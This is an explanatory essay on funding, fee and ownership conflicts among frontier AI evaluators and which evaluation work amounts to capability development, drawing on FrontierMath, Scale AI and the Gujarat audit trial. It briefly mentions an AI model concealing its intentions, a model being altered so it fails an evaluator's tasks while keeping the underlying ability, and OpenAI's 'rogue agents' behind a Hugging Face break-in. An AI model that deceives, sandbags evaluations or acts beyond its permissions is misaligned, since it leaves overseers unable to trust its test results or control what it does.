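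How much this matters depends on what Goodfire is supposed to produce. OpenAI says its own researchers will be the main readers of Goodfire's assessments and will use them to make safety improvements, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. This looks much like contract work to Mowshowitz. A contractor can give private advice without misleading anyone, even if one of its investors has a stake in the outcome. The arrangement becomes a problem if OpenAI presents the work to the public as independent assessment, because helping to debug a training run can also mean helping to build the model.

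AEF-1 treats the tested company and its competitors differently. One clause requires that the tested company did not exercise "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. Another requires the evaluator to disclose any equity stake that a competitor holds in it. If Anthropic still owns part of Goodfire, Goodfire would have to disclose the stake when assessing OpenAI, but the stake alone would not disqualify it. Bak-Coleman considers this a loophole and points out that a competitor could control an evaluator without breaching the first clause.

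A ban on evaluators investing in frontier AI companies would also not cover the Goodfire case, because there the frontier AI company invested in the evaluator. To cover it, a rule would also have to restrict who can fund evaluators.

### Government evaluators

The AI Security Institute and CAISI have no shareholders and do not need fees from the companies they test. Both belong to departments that also promote the AI industry, so their conflicts of interest are more likely to come from government policy than from a contract.

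The AI Security Institute is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It grew out of a task force to which the government gave an initial £100 million in 2023, a sum few private evaluators could have raised at the time. Companies have contributed to at least one of its programmes, the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were among the backers when it launched in 2025. The fund supports outside researchers and does not pay for the institute's tests of Anthropic's models, but it does mean that the institute has a company it tests as a project partner.

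The same department is responsible for attracting AI investment and spreading the use of AI through the economy. In 2025 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to explore using their models in public services. It also houses a unit set up to back British AI companies. A minister could therefore receive a worrying report about a model from one part of the department while another part was negotiating with its developer.

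CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the US Department of Commerce. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and for the 2024 financial year Congress allowed it up to $10 million, far less than the British body had at the start. Companies have given it expertise and access to models. METR and many frontier AI companies joined a research consortium that NIST set up around the institute. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before and after release.

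The Commerce Department renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025 and made support for American innovation an explicit part of its work. The department also assigned CAISI to be the industry's main point of contact for testing and to help resist foreign regulation that the department considered burdensome. A month later President Trump ordered the department to promote exports of American AI. CAISI therefore tests products that its parent department promotes abroad, and a severe finding about an American model could make that harder.

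A ban on investing would be difficult to apply to government evaluators. The US government already holds shares in Intel. If it bought shares in a frontier AI company, CAISI would be testing models from a company its own government partly owned, even if neither CAISI nor its staff held any shares. A rule that covered only the evaluating organisation would allow this, while one that covered the whole government could disqualify CAISI because of an investment made by officials who had no role in testing.

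### Rules on building models

The conflict rules described above deal mostly with money and staff, and none includes a promise never to train a frontier model. Apollo comes closest, saying that it "never will actively train AI models for catastrophically dangerous behavior", but this would not stop it from building a capable, well-behaved model. METR publishes rules about whose money it may take, and promises to reduce conflicts where possible and disclose the rest in its reports.

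The omission is understandable, because training a frontier model takes more money and computing power than METR, Apollo or Transluce could hope to raise. Such a promise would barely restrict them today. It would restrict a large firm like Accenture more, since Accenture could afford to enter the business or buy a company already in it. It would also matter to a start-up whose investors might later want it to use its knowledge of models to build them.

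The question could soon arise in practice, because Anthropic is looking for more evaluators and said in October that it was in early discussions with Hugging Face. Hugging Face trains small models that are well below the frontier, so a ban limited to frontier models would not exclude it. A ban on training any general-purpose model would exclude it, even though its experience of building models is part of what equips it to examine Anthropic's.

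## Which evaluation work counts as capability development

A rule against building frontier models would obviously stop an evaluator from training one. Evaluators are more likely to do something less clear-cut, such as making a test or a tool that helps a frontier AI company train its next model. Three questions help to decide whether such work counts as building:

1. Does the output make a frontier model more capable?
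2. Does a frontier AI company receive it?
3. Does the evaluator gain if the model improves?

If all three answers are yes, the evaluator is developing capabilities for its own benefit, and a bar should cover the work even if the evaluator never trains a model itself. An evaluator benefits if its income or share value rises as models get better, so repeat orders for a product that improves models count, but a fixed grant doesn't. If the work helps a company but doesn't benefit the evaluator in this way, it may still speed up AI, but it gives the evaluator no motive to distort a report. Disclosure, or limits on who receives the work, may then be enough.

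### How a test becomes training material

The boundary is hard to draw because the same task can be used to measure a model or to train it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training then adjusts the model to use the successful methods more often. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that tracks AI progress. They report that frontier AI companies buy environments for this kind of training, such as a simulated computer with certain tools, and tasks to attempt in them, each with an instruction and a grader.

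Suppose a software project has a bug that makes one of its automatic checks fail. The instruction is to fix the bug, and the grader reruns the checks after each attempt. A model succeeds in 2 of 64 attempts. An evaluator would only record the success rate of about 3%. A developer could use the same 64 scores to train the model to be more likely to repeat what worked, then run the task again without changing it.

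A test is useful for training only if the model sometimes passes and sometimes fails. Otherwise every attempt gets the same score, and comparing attempts gives no information about how to improve the model. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% to 3% at the start of training. A test of a dangerous ability that no model yet has may therefore be useless for training this year but become valuable next year, if models begin to pass it occasionally.

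Developers want these tasks much more for training than for testing, by a ratio of 10 or 20 to one according to an employee of a start-up that makes environments. Tasks typically cost $200 to $2,000 each, and contracts often reach six or seven figures a quarter. An evaluator with a large collection of graded tasks therefore has something frontier AI companies would pay for. In a personal post, *The case for AGI safety products*, Apollo's head, Marius Hobbhahn, warned about organisations "getting pulled sideways". They may start by selling safety evaluations and then discover that their customers also want capability evaluations and training environments, which are more profitable.

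The three questions give different answers for different kinds of work:

| Work | Makes a frontier model more capable? | A frontier AI company receives it? | Evaluator gains if the model improves? | Treatment under a bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation tools | During the test, and later if others reuse them | Only if the evaluator shares them | Not usually | Allow |
| Public benchmarks | If companies train on them | All of them can | Not usually | Allow |
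| Private tasks shared with one developer | Probably, if they guide its training | One does | Possibly, through further orders | Forbid exclusive access |
| Training environments for sale | Yes, by design | Yes | Yes | Forbid |
| Interpretability tools | If they help to fix training | Often | If companies pay for that help | Allow diagnosis, forbid help with training |
| Monitoring products | Indirectly | If it is a customer | Somewhat, as more people use AI agents | Allow, with limits on what developers receive |
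| Safety training of small open models | Only if the method carries over | If the evaluator publishes | No | Allow |

### Elicitation tools and public benchmarks

An elicitation tool can improve a model's results without changing the model. A common example is a harness, the software that gives a model its tools, tracks its progress and lets it retry after a mistake. Elicitation also makes evaluators harder to fool. METR (2024) points out that a company could alter a model to fail the evaluator's particular tasks while keeping most of the underlying ability, which is harder to hide from an evaluator that tries many approaches.

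A harness that improves a model's performance in a test could also improve it for paying customers. But the companies that build models already know a lot about getting good results from them, and they share some of this knowledge with evaluators. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes giving evaluators specific advice on elicitation and asking them to run at least one baseline test in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool.

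Companies get nothing from an evaluator's harness unless the evaluator publishes it, and then they all get the same thing. METR eventually publishes much of its work on methods, tasks and infrastructure, but it is stricter about what it learns from companies. Under the policy in METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

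Handing elicitation to a separate organisation would not solve much. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that some methods require repeated trials on the particular model. Whoever develops them may therefore need as much access as the evaluator. A bar should allow elicitation, but an evaluator that built a harness for one company's commercial use would be doing that company's product development.

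Public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models, raise a different problem because any company can train on them. Barber and Denain mention training environments based on prominent benchmarks. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that if everyone scores 95% on a benchmark, companies may be training on it. Such training makes the benchmark a poor measure and may make models somewhat better at its tasks. But the benchmark's creators have favoured no company and usually earn nothing from the improvement, so they have no conflict of interest that a bar would remove.

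OpenAI recommends private or newly written tasks where possible, so that a model can't succeed by remembering the answers. This works only if the evaluator controls who sees the tasks.

### FrontierMath and private tasks

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. The problems were private, and many people assumed that AI companies could not see them. On December 20, OpenAI announced its o3 model and said it had solved about 25% of the problems. The same day, Epoch AI updated its paper to thank OpenAI for its support. A LessWrong forum user then complained in a post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying.

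Epoch AI published the terms of its agreement with OpenAI in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a holdout set of 50, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the full set, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It had also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly.

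Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, apologised in a reply to the LessWrong post and said Epoch AI should have insisted on being open with the mathematicians. Besiroglu also said OpenAI had made a "verbal agreement" not to use the problems in training.

Several commenters argued that OpenAI could benefit without breaking that agreement. A developer tries many small models and partly trained versions to see which changes work. A difficult test that it can run at any time helps it decide which changes to keep, whereas a single score for the finished model comes too late. One commenter doubted that the benchmark's problems would matter much to a company with so many others to train on. Another explained how the benchmark could help development but still thought it did more good than harm, because informing the public was worth some acceleration.

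The holdout set was meant to address a separate worry, that OpenAI's scores might overstate what its models could do. *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, by the economist Paul Romer, called for a test on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen. Romer objected that OpenAI would also own the statements of the holdout problems. Keeping the solutions secret helps, but a company with the problems could pay mathematicians to solve them.

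FrontierMath probably gave OpenAI some help in developing its models, and no other AI company had access to it. Epoch AI's fee did not depend on whether the models improved. But OpenAI then commissioned a harder set of problems, and a supplier that hopes for another order has reason to make something its customer finds useful. A bar only on training models would have allowed this arrangement.

Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, later acknowledged in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that OpenAI's exclusive access had reduced confidence in the results for OpenAI's models. Epoch AI promised to keep ownership of future benchmarks, offer AI companies access on equal terms, and name the funders to contributors and the public. The existing arrangement remained, and the results page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, discloses OpenAI's funding and its exclusive access to some of the problems. Equal access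 would stop an evaluator from favouring one company, but it could also give several companies a useful development tool.

### Mechanize, Scale AI and the sale of training material

In April 2025, three researchers from Epoch AI announced a company that would make such tools. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) said in *Announcing Mechanize, Inc* that they would create simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data from which AI agents could learn to do people's jobs. Their aim was "the full automation of the economy", and they estimated that American workers alone were paid about $18 trillion a year. One of their investors, Nat Friedman, had earlier funded a pilot of FrontierMath.

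Mechanize sells products meant to make models more capable. Its natural buyers are the companies that train those models, and its owners profit if the products work. The answer to all three questions is therefore yes, even if Mechanize never trains a frontier model. An evaluator that opened a similar business would have a direct financial interest in the progress of the models it tested.

When Mechanize was founded, critics directed much of their anger at Epoch AI. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) quotes one who took the news as near confirmation that Epoch AI's research was "directly feeding into frontier capability work". The founding of Mechanize shows that people who study and measure AI have skills that are useful for improving it, but it doesn't show that Epoch AI handed over its tasks.

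Sevilla replied in June that Epoch AI was not a company incubator and that its staff held varied views about AI. Another co-founder, Hobbhahn, had left to start Apollo Research, so former Epoch AI staff had founded both a safety evaluator and a supplier of training material. Sevilla added that if staff wanted to make money from work they had done at Epoch AI, it might negotiate a deal with them at a fair price. Such a deal could let Epoch AI earn money from training products while it continued to evaluate models trained on them. A bar should therefore treat income from licensing tasks for training the same as income from selling them.

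Scale AI supplied training data to Google, OpenAI and Meta, and in May 2024 it also began publishing rankings of frontier models. *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024) described the company as a "third-party model evaluator" and promised neutral rankings based on private tests. Supplying training data was capability development, but the private tests were not if no developer received them.

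In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay about $15 billion for 49% of Scale, without voting rights, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). The deal raised concerns that Meta could learn about its competitors' work. Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025) reported that OpenAI was winding down its work with Scale and that Google planned to end its relationship with the company. OpenAI's finance chief had at first signalled that OpenAI would keep working with Scale.

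Scale insisted that it remained independent. In *What Meta's Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors*, Lennon and Levinson (2025) promised that Meta would have no access to Scale's internal systems or other customers' confidential information. Wang would stay on Scale's board but take no part in daily operations, and directors would recuse themselves where they had a conflict. Wang's interim successor, Jason Droege, said that Meta had "no preferential access" (Bloomberg, *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup's Independence After Meta Deal*, 2025).

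Lennon and Levinson did not mention the rankings, and Scale continued to rank Meta's competitors while Meta owned almost half its shares. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) describes another public ranking, which Scale launched in September using votes from contributors in more than 100 countries. In December, Liu's *Introducing the 2025 SEAL Models of the Year Awards* (2025) announced prizes for the best models. By then, Scale had published more than 450 evaluations that year.

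Scale's data business would have failed the three-question test both before and after Meta bought a large stake in the company. But its customers had been willing to buy from a supplier that worked for many developers, and their known objections came when Meta, one of those developers, invested. They seem to have worried more about a rival owning part of their supplier than about an evaluator selling training material. People who read Scale's rankings had reason to worry about both, because Scale was already selling to the companies it ranked before Meta invested.

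### Interpretability, monitoring and small models

Interpretability tools can serve both safety and development. Hobbhahn lists Goodfire's tools among products that might both make AI safer and earn a profit, and argues that a working method would be easy to apply to many kinds of problem. Those problems include faults in a training run, which Goodfire has agreed to help OpenAI debug. A researcher who uses the software to report that a model hides its intentions is doing evaluation, but the same researcher using the same software is doing development when paid to repair the training run.

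Monitoring products affect capability less directly. A tool such as Apollo's Watcher doesn't make the underlying model more capable, but a business that uses it may give AI agents more work. One commenter on Hobbhahn's post argued that this is an advantage, because better oversight makes AI more valuable to use and so attracts investment in safety. Apollo would gain from wider use of agents in general, so it has less of a stake in any particular model than a supplier of training environments does.

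Hobbhahn warns, however, that companies can also use monitors to analyse models' capabilities, and that this may be the more profitable use. Records of where an agent failed could help its developer choose what to train next. Apollo could sell Watcher to a bank without helping a frontier AI company in this way. Selling the failure records to the agent's developer would be much closer to selling training material.

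An evaluator may also want to train a small model that anyone can download, for example to check whether a proposed method makes it more honest. The model would be far below the frontier, but a developer might apply the method to a larger one. Some safety methods, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, can also make models more helpful. But an evaluator that publishes the method and earns nothing from its use favours no company and has no stake in the result. A limit on the computing power used for training would let this research continue and would be fairly easy to check.

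### Whether testing speeds up development

Some critics object to capability testing itself, regardless of who does it or how they are paid. Paul Christiano replied to them in 2023 in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. He had helped launch ARC Evals, the team that became METR, and wrote the reply at the team's request. Christiano accepted that evaluations could speed up AI by leading investors who had underestimated the models to put in more money, and by helping researchers understand the models' limits and find better ways to overcome them.

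Christiano nevertheless made what he called a "wild guess" that the benefits of sharing this information were five to ten times as large as the harms. Developers already know their models well from working with them, so published results are most useful to outsiders, including officials who might act on the danger. The companies were also already pushing so hard that more enthusiasm would add little. Faster progress now also uses up easy improvements that would otherwise come later. Christiano guessed that if work on AI agents sped up progress by one day, about half of that gain would be lost later.

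That argument is stronger for test results than for the tasks themselves. Christiano thought recent progress had come mainly from larger and more efficient models and had depended little on a detailed understanding of their abilities. Training on graded tasks has since become central to frontier development, and Barber and Denain call creating tasks and environments a key bottleneck. Developers can now train directly on an evaluator's tasks, which is not one of the two routes Christiano considered.

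The usual reply is that companies would build the same tests anyway. One commenter on *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* considered this the main issue. Testing something that the public will soon try with a model adds little risk, but building a better agent that nobody else would have built may add some. Developers have their own teams making environments, and a founder told Barber and Denain that more of this work was moving in-house. But developers still buy from outside, and suppliers find it hard to expand without losing quality, so the reply is more convincing for routine programming tasks than for tasks that need rare experts. Even for expert tasks, a developer with enough money may find another supplier, as OpenAI might have done if Epoch AI had refused to write FrontierMath.

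If evaluators avoided elicitation for fear of speeding up AI, their tests would be misleading. When Britain's AI Security Institute increased the computing budget tenfold for a set of cyberattack tests, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. An evaluator that stopped at the lower budget could have reassured officials about a model that a well-funded attacker could make much more dangerous. OpenAI cites this result and calls avoidable weak elicitation "a measurement failure".

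Another commenter on Christiano's post worried that companies might compete for the highest score on a danger test to prove that their model was the most capable. The commenter suggested publishing only the best result on each task, without naming the model that achieved it. Officials would still learn what AI can do, but not which company needed stronger safeguards.

### What evaluators have promised

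In its written position on work that might advance AI, Epoch AI says that it is "not an AI development company" but accepts that many of its projects may advance the state of the art. It will take on projects that speed up or slow down AI as long as their main purpose is to improve public understanding. FrontierMath could pass this test, because Epoch AI wanted the benchmark to inform the public about AI's mathematical ability. Outsiders can't easily check an organisation's purpose, so Epoch AI's promises about ownership, access and funding offer better protection.

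METR's conflict-of-interest and confidentiality rules deal with bias and leaks more than with what developers might gain from its published tasks and methods. ARC Evals was more cautious in 2023, when it described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude but withheld the transcripts and details of the agents it had built. Christiano thought the team should eventually share much more.

An evaluator could also make developers promise not to train on its tasks, but would struggle to enforce the promise. Barber and Denain found that suppliers often don't know how customers use their environments. A mathematician who contributed to FrontierMath doubted that even a written agreement with OpenAI would be reassuring, because it was unclear how anyone would check that OpenAI had kept it. A workable rule would instead limit what evaluators sell or share, and with whom, and require them to disclose it.

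## What fees, donations and shareholdings do to an evaluator's findings

An evaluator that sells no training material can still have a financial stake in its findings. It may take fees from the company it tests or from that company's competitors, and the evaluator, its staff or its donors may own shares in an AI company. A bar on investing would cover the evaluator's own shares but not its fees, and the best evidence that money changes findings concerns fees.

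### Which way each tie pushes

| Money tie | Likely effect on a report about the tested company | Would a bar on investing remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fees from the tested company | Milder | No |
| Fees from a competitor | Harsher, or milder if the evaluator hopes to work for every developer | No |
| Shares held by the evaluator or its staff | Milder if the shares are in the tested company, harsher if they are in a competitor | Yes, if it covers staff |
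| Donors who hold shares in AI companies | The same as for the evaluator's own shares, but weaker | Only if it covers donors |

The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions cover pay linked to results, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). But a fixed fee doesn't remove the pressure to be lenient, because a company can pay in full for a harsh report and hire another evaluator next time.

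Fees from a competitor of the company being evaluated have a less predictable effect. An evaluator that earned most of its income from OpenAI might please OpenAI by criticising Anthropic. An evaluator that hoped to work for both would benefit from a reputation for mild reports, because each company can read what it wrote about the other.

It isn't always obvious which findings are good news for an evaluator who owns shares in the developer. A report that a model can break into well-defended networks may both alarm officials and impress investors, while a finding that it deceives its users is unlikely to impress investors.

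Some organisations that test models own shares across the industry. Epoch AI says it invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. Such an investor has little reason to favour one company over another, but some reason to avoid findings that would hurt them all. Ordinary index funds also hold shares in Google's parent company and Meta, so a bar that covered staff would need to exempt broad funds, or many people with a pension would breach it.

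A donor's shares affect an evaluator only indirectly, through the evaluator's hope of another grant, and the evaluator may not know what the donor owns. Donors probably have more influence over which evaluators exist than over what those evaluators report. If donors fund groups whose questions and methods they like, the whole field may come to share their outlook without anyone altering a report.

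### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence on fees comes from pollution auditors in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 a court-ordered scheme has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit, and each plant has hired and paid its own auditor. The scheme had safeguards: the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification.

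The safeguards did not work. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind, cost around 40,000 rupees ($800). At the lower price, many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year trial with the state regulator at 473 plants. They divided the plants at random, left 240 under the old system and made four changes at the other 233:

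1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees ($900), enough for a proper audit and a modest profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

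Late in the trial, the engineers also made unannounced checks at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Auditors were apparently making up figures that would pass without attracting attention.

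Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new one. The improvement therefore didn't depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

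Plants responded by cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system make the effect look larger, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings.

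The researchers made several changes together, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. Two comparisons, neither of them randomised, suggest that accuracy pay and repeat checks both mattered. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, and audit firms that the engineers had recently checked became more accurate at plants under the old system too. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Central payment achieves little if plants can still choose a lenient auditor, and a plant could bribe even a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the readings.

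The trial therefore doesn't show that a central fund would make AI evaluators more honest if companies still chose them and nobody checked their work. Some cheating continued even under the full package, where 39% of auditors' particulate readings fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers'.

A second trial in Gujarat tested whether more frequent government inspections would reduce pollution. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report for policymakers, presents preliminary results. Doubling inspections from about two to four a year led to more citations but no significant fall in pollution. The researchers attribute this to the several steps that still separated an inspection from a penalty. Extra visits by AI evaluators might likewise achieve little if nobody had to act on what they found.

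Differences between auditing pollution and evaluating AI limit how far these results apply. Engineers can measure the same chimney again within days using the same equipment. To repeat an AI evaluation, a second team would need the same version of the model, comparable tools and the company's permission. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms working in the trial's first year and a regulator that could cut off a plant's electricity. AI has far fewer qualified evaluators, and most places have no comparable regulator for it. The trial is better evidence that examiners are more lenient when the companies they examine choose and pay them than of how much leniency to expect in AI.

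### Consulting fees and credit ratings

MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices* describes a study by Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, which found that auditors were more likely to tolerate earnings management when clients paid them large fees for other work. Earnings management means choosing accounting methods that make profits look the way managers want. Share prices also tended to lag on the day companies disclosed unexpectedly large nonaudit fees, which the researchers called "modest evidence" that investors saw a greater risk of poor audits.

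Other researchers have not consistently found the same effect on audits, and *Non-audit service fees and financial reporting quality*, which pools earlier results, calls the evidence inconclusive. Companies that buy a lot of advice may be growing quickly or merging, which could itself make their accounts look unusual. Studies more consistently find that such fees damage investors' trust than that they damage the audit. Both kinds of damage matter for a firm like Accenture, which tests Claude and helps clients use it, because its reports are useful only if outsiders believe them.

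Credit ratings provide more direct evidence. Rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the grade. In 2010 India's financial regulator made agencies disclose which borrowers also bought other services from them, such as advice on managing risk. Baghai and Becker (2015), in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, used the disclosures to compare ratings that different agencies gave the same company in the same year. Agencies that sold the company other services rated it 0.3 notches higher on average than agencies that didn't. A notch is one step on the scale, such as from A to A+. The difference was bigger when the company paid more for those services.

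Companies that bought advice from their rating agency defaulted more often than others with the same rating, so their higher ratings were probably too generous. A company might buy advice from the agency that already understands it best, but that would not explain the extra defaults. The comparison lacks the random assignment used in Gujarat, but it is closer to the position of an AI evaluator with several kinds of business.

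Comparisons between types of debt are easier to dispute. InvestmentNews' *Credit raters favor companies that pay them the most* reports on an analysis of 30 years of Moody's ratings. No government with an A rating defaulted, but 1.8% of A-rated corporate bonds did, as did 27.2% of A-rated securities backed by mortgages and other loans. Countries and cities paid about half as much for ratings as issuers of the riskier debt. Moody's told Fortune (2011) that the research relied disproportionately on the financial crisis. The objection is reasonable because falling house prices hit many mortgage securities at once, and agencies could have misjudged that risk regardless of their fees.

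Changing who pays for credit ratings doesn't reliably improve them. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared three agencies paid by borrowers with Egan-Jones, which investors pay. Of those three, Standard & Poor's was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate.

Investors sometimes want generous ratings too. Rules may require an insurer to hold more capital against a poorly rated bond, so a higher rating lets it earn the bond's high interest while holding less capital. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields, as such investors would want. AI evaluators could face similar pressure if businesses that use AI models paid for their reports. A bank that needed a satisfactory evaluation before it could use a model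 might prefer a lenient evaluator as much as the developer would.

### Who funds the evaluations that companies cite

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, starts from 75 public system cards, the documents in which companies describe a model and its test results. It links every evaluation cited in the cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders.

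Researchers mapped 519 evaluations and found that companies ran 68% of them themselves, while outsiders ran the other 166 or so. The same outside evaluators appeared in different companies' model cards, and some received money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate. A small group of charities, companies and governments supplied much of the funding, and the researchers calculated that chance alone would not have produced so much concentration.

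The map shows who could have influence but not whether they used it. It doesn't compare evaluators' findings with an independent measurement, as the Gujarat engineers did. Funding might also be concentrated simply because few donors have taken an interest in a new and technical field. The researchers could trace only what evaluators and funders disclosed. Companies also decide which evaluations to cite, so a critical report might be missing from the cards.

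Money may also influence which questions evaluators ask. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Goswami et al., 2025) examined evaluations by developers and outsiders. It found that tests of general capability were widespread, while coverage of bias, privacy, environmental impact and labour practices was uneven. Funders' priorities could be one reason, but so could the difficulty of measuring social effects.

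Researchers could test for bias using Baghai and Becker's method. Evaluators with different funders would examine the same version of a model with the same access, and the researchers would check whether those with a stake in the developer reported milder results. Because there are so few outside evaluators, the researchers would need to repeat this on many models to tell a funding effect from ordinary differences in skill.

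### Donors who own shares in AI companies

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) explains why he criticizes donors with stakes in AI companies. He mapped links among AI companies, wealthy investors, charities and the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum. He found that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support many of the evaluators, though he allows for exceptions and says the map is not exhaustive.

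He asks readers to imagine the same structure in the oil industry, with BP and Shell being examined, and asks whether the public would trust the examiners because a charity stood between them and the companies' investors. He suggests that, by METR's own test of independence in appearance, such links might leave outsiders with "materially less trust in the assessment".

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems, is a recent example. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI with two METR researchers investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Redwood's $36m grant came from Coefficient Giving, which helped start Apollo Research under its former name, Open Philanthropy. Most of the $7 billion Coefficient has given away came from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and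 his wife, Cari Tuna, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic.

Here the donor had a financial interest in Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, the company under investigation. In principle, that gave the donor a reason to prefer a harsh report, so the usual worry about leniency doesn't apply. The oil comparison is also imperfect, because the donor's fortune was made mainly at Facebook and depends much less on Anthropic than an oil company's money depends on oil.

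Evaluators can answer that they have many donors. METR says that support from "a wide range of independent donors" keeps its work trustworthy, and its supporters include old foundations as well as donors with technology money. An evaluator with many donors can upset one and still have funding from the others, but this protection is weaker if several donors own the same shares. METR's published list gives no amounts, so outsiders can't tell how much it would lose if a particular donor left. METR also receives money from pooled funds, such as Longview Philanthropy's, and its list doesn't name the individual donors to those funds.

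Bak-Coleman also expects the reply that some investors have moved their stakes to charitable vehicles. This removes most of the donor's chance of personal profit, but the charity still has more to give away when the shares rise. TNW points out that if AI shares fell sharply, money for scrutinising AI would shrink when the need for it might be growing.

The sums may soon be much larger. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, and that the company was valued at $965 billion when it filed confidentially for a stock-market listing. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects new AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Semafor describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic executives and a likely channel for much of this money.

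METR bans donations from frontier company employees, but such money might still reach it through a charity. An Anthropic founder could give shares to a charity that later decided, without the founder's direction, to support METR. Berger told Semafor that Coefficient was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". A charity could weaken the link by selling donated AI shares promptly and investing the proceeds elsewhere. But donors may be reluctant to sell before they give. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that would-be buyers have struggled to find employees willing to sell their shares, and that many staff seem to think the company is undervalued.

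The best reply is that donors don't control findings. A donor who gives a general grant need not choose which model is tested, approve the methods or see the report before publication. Many of these donors also support AI safety work because they fear what AI might do, so pleasing them could mean exaggerating a danger rather than hiding it. Berger defends philanthropy's role by arguing that governments move slowly and companies should not regulate themselves.

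As a way of paying evaluators, donations are more like the central fund in Gujarat than a client's fee, because the tested company cannot withhold them. Bak-Coleman has identified links that could reasonably reduce public trust, but he has not shown that a donor changed a finding. Excluding every donor with AI shares would take away much of evaluators' independent income and might push them towards company fees, where the evidence of bias is stronger. Evaluators could instead publish the size of large grants, their major donors' AI holdings and the terms that prevent donors from influencing reports.

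### Pooled funds, levies and state money

Anthropic has said it would prefer a common fund to paying Accenture directly. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes such a fund, to which frontier AI companies would contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. A company that spent $100 billion would pay $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the evaluators and rotate them after a set period. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring in the first contributors.

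The sums look modest beside the $200 million or more a year that Anthropic expects to invest in its work with Accenture. A company could also threaten to leave a voluntary fund after a damaging report. Meta partly solved this problem for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about removing posts, by putting $130 million into a trust. Meta cannot take the money back, but the board still needs the company to add more when the trust runs low.

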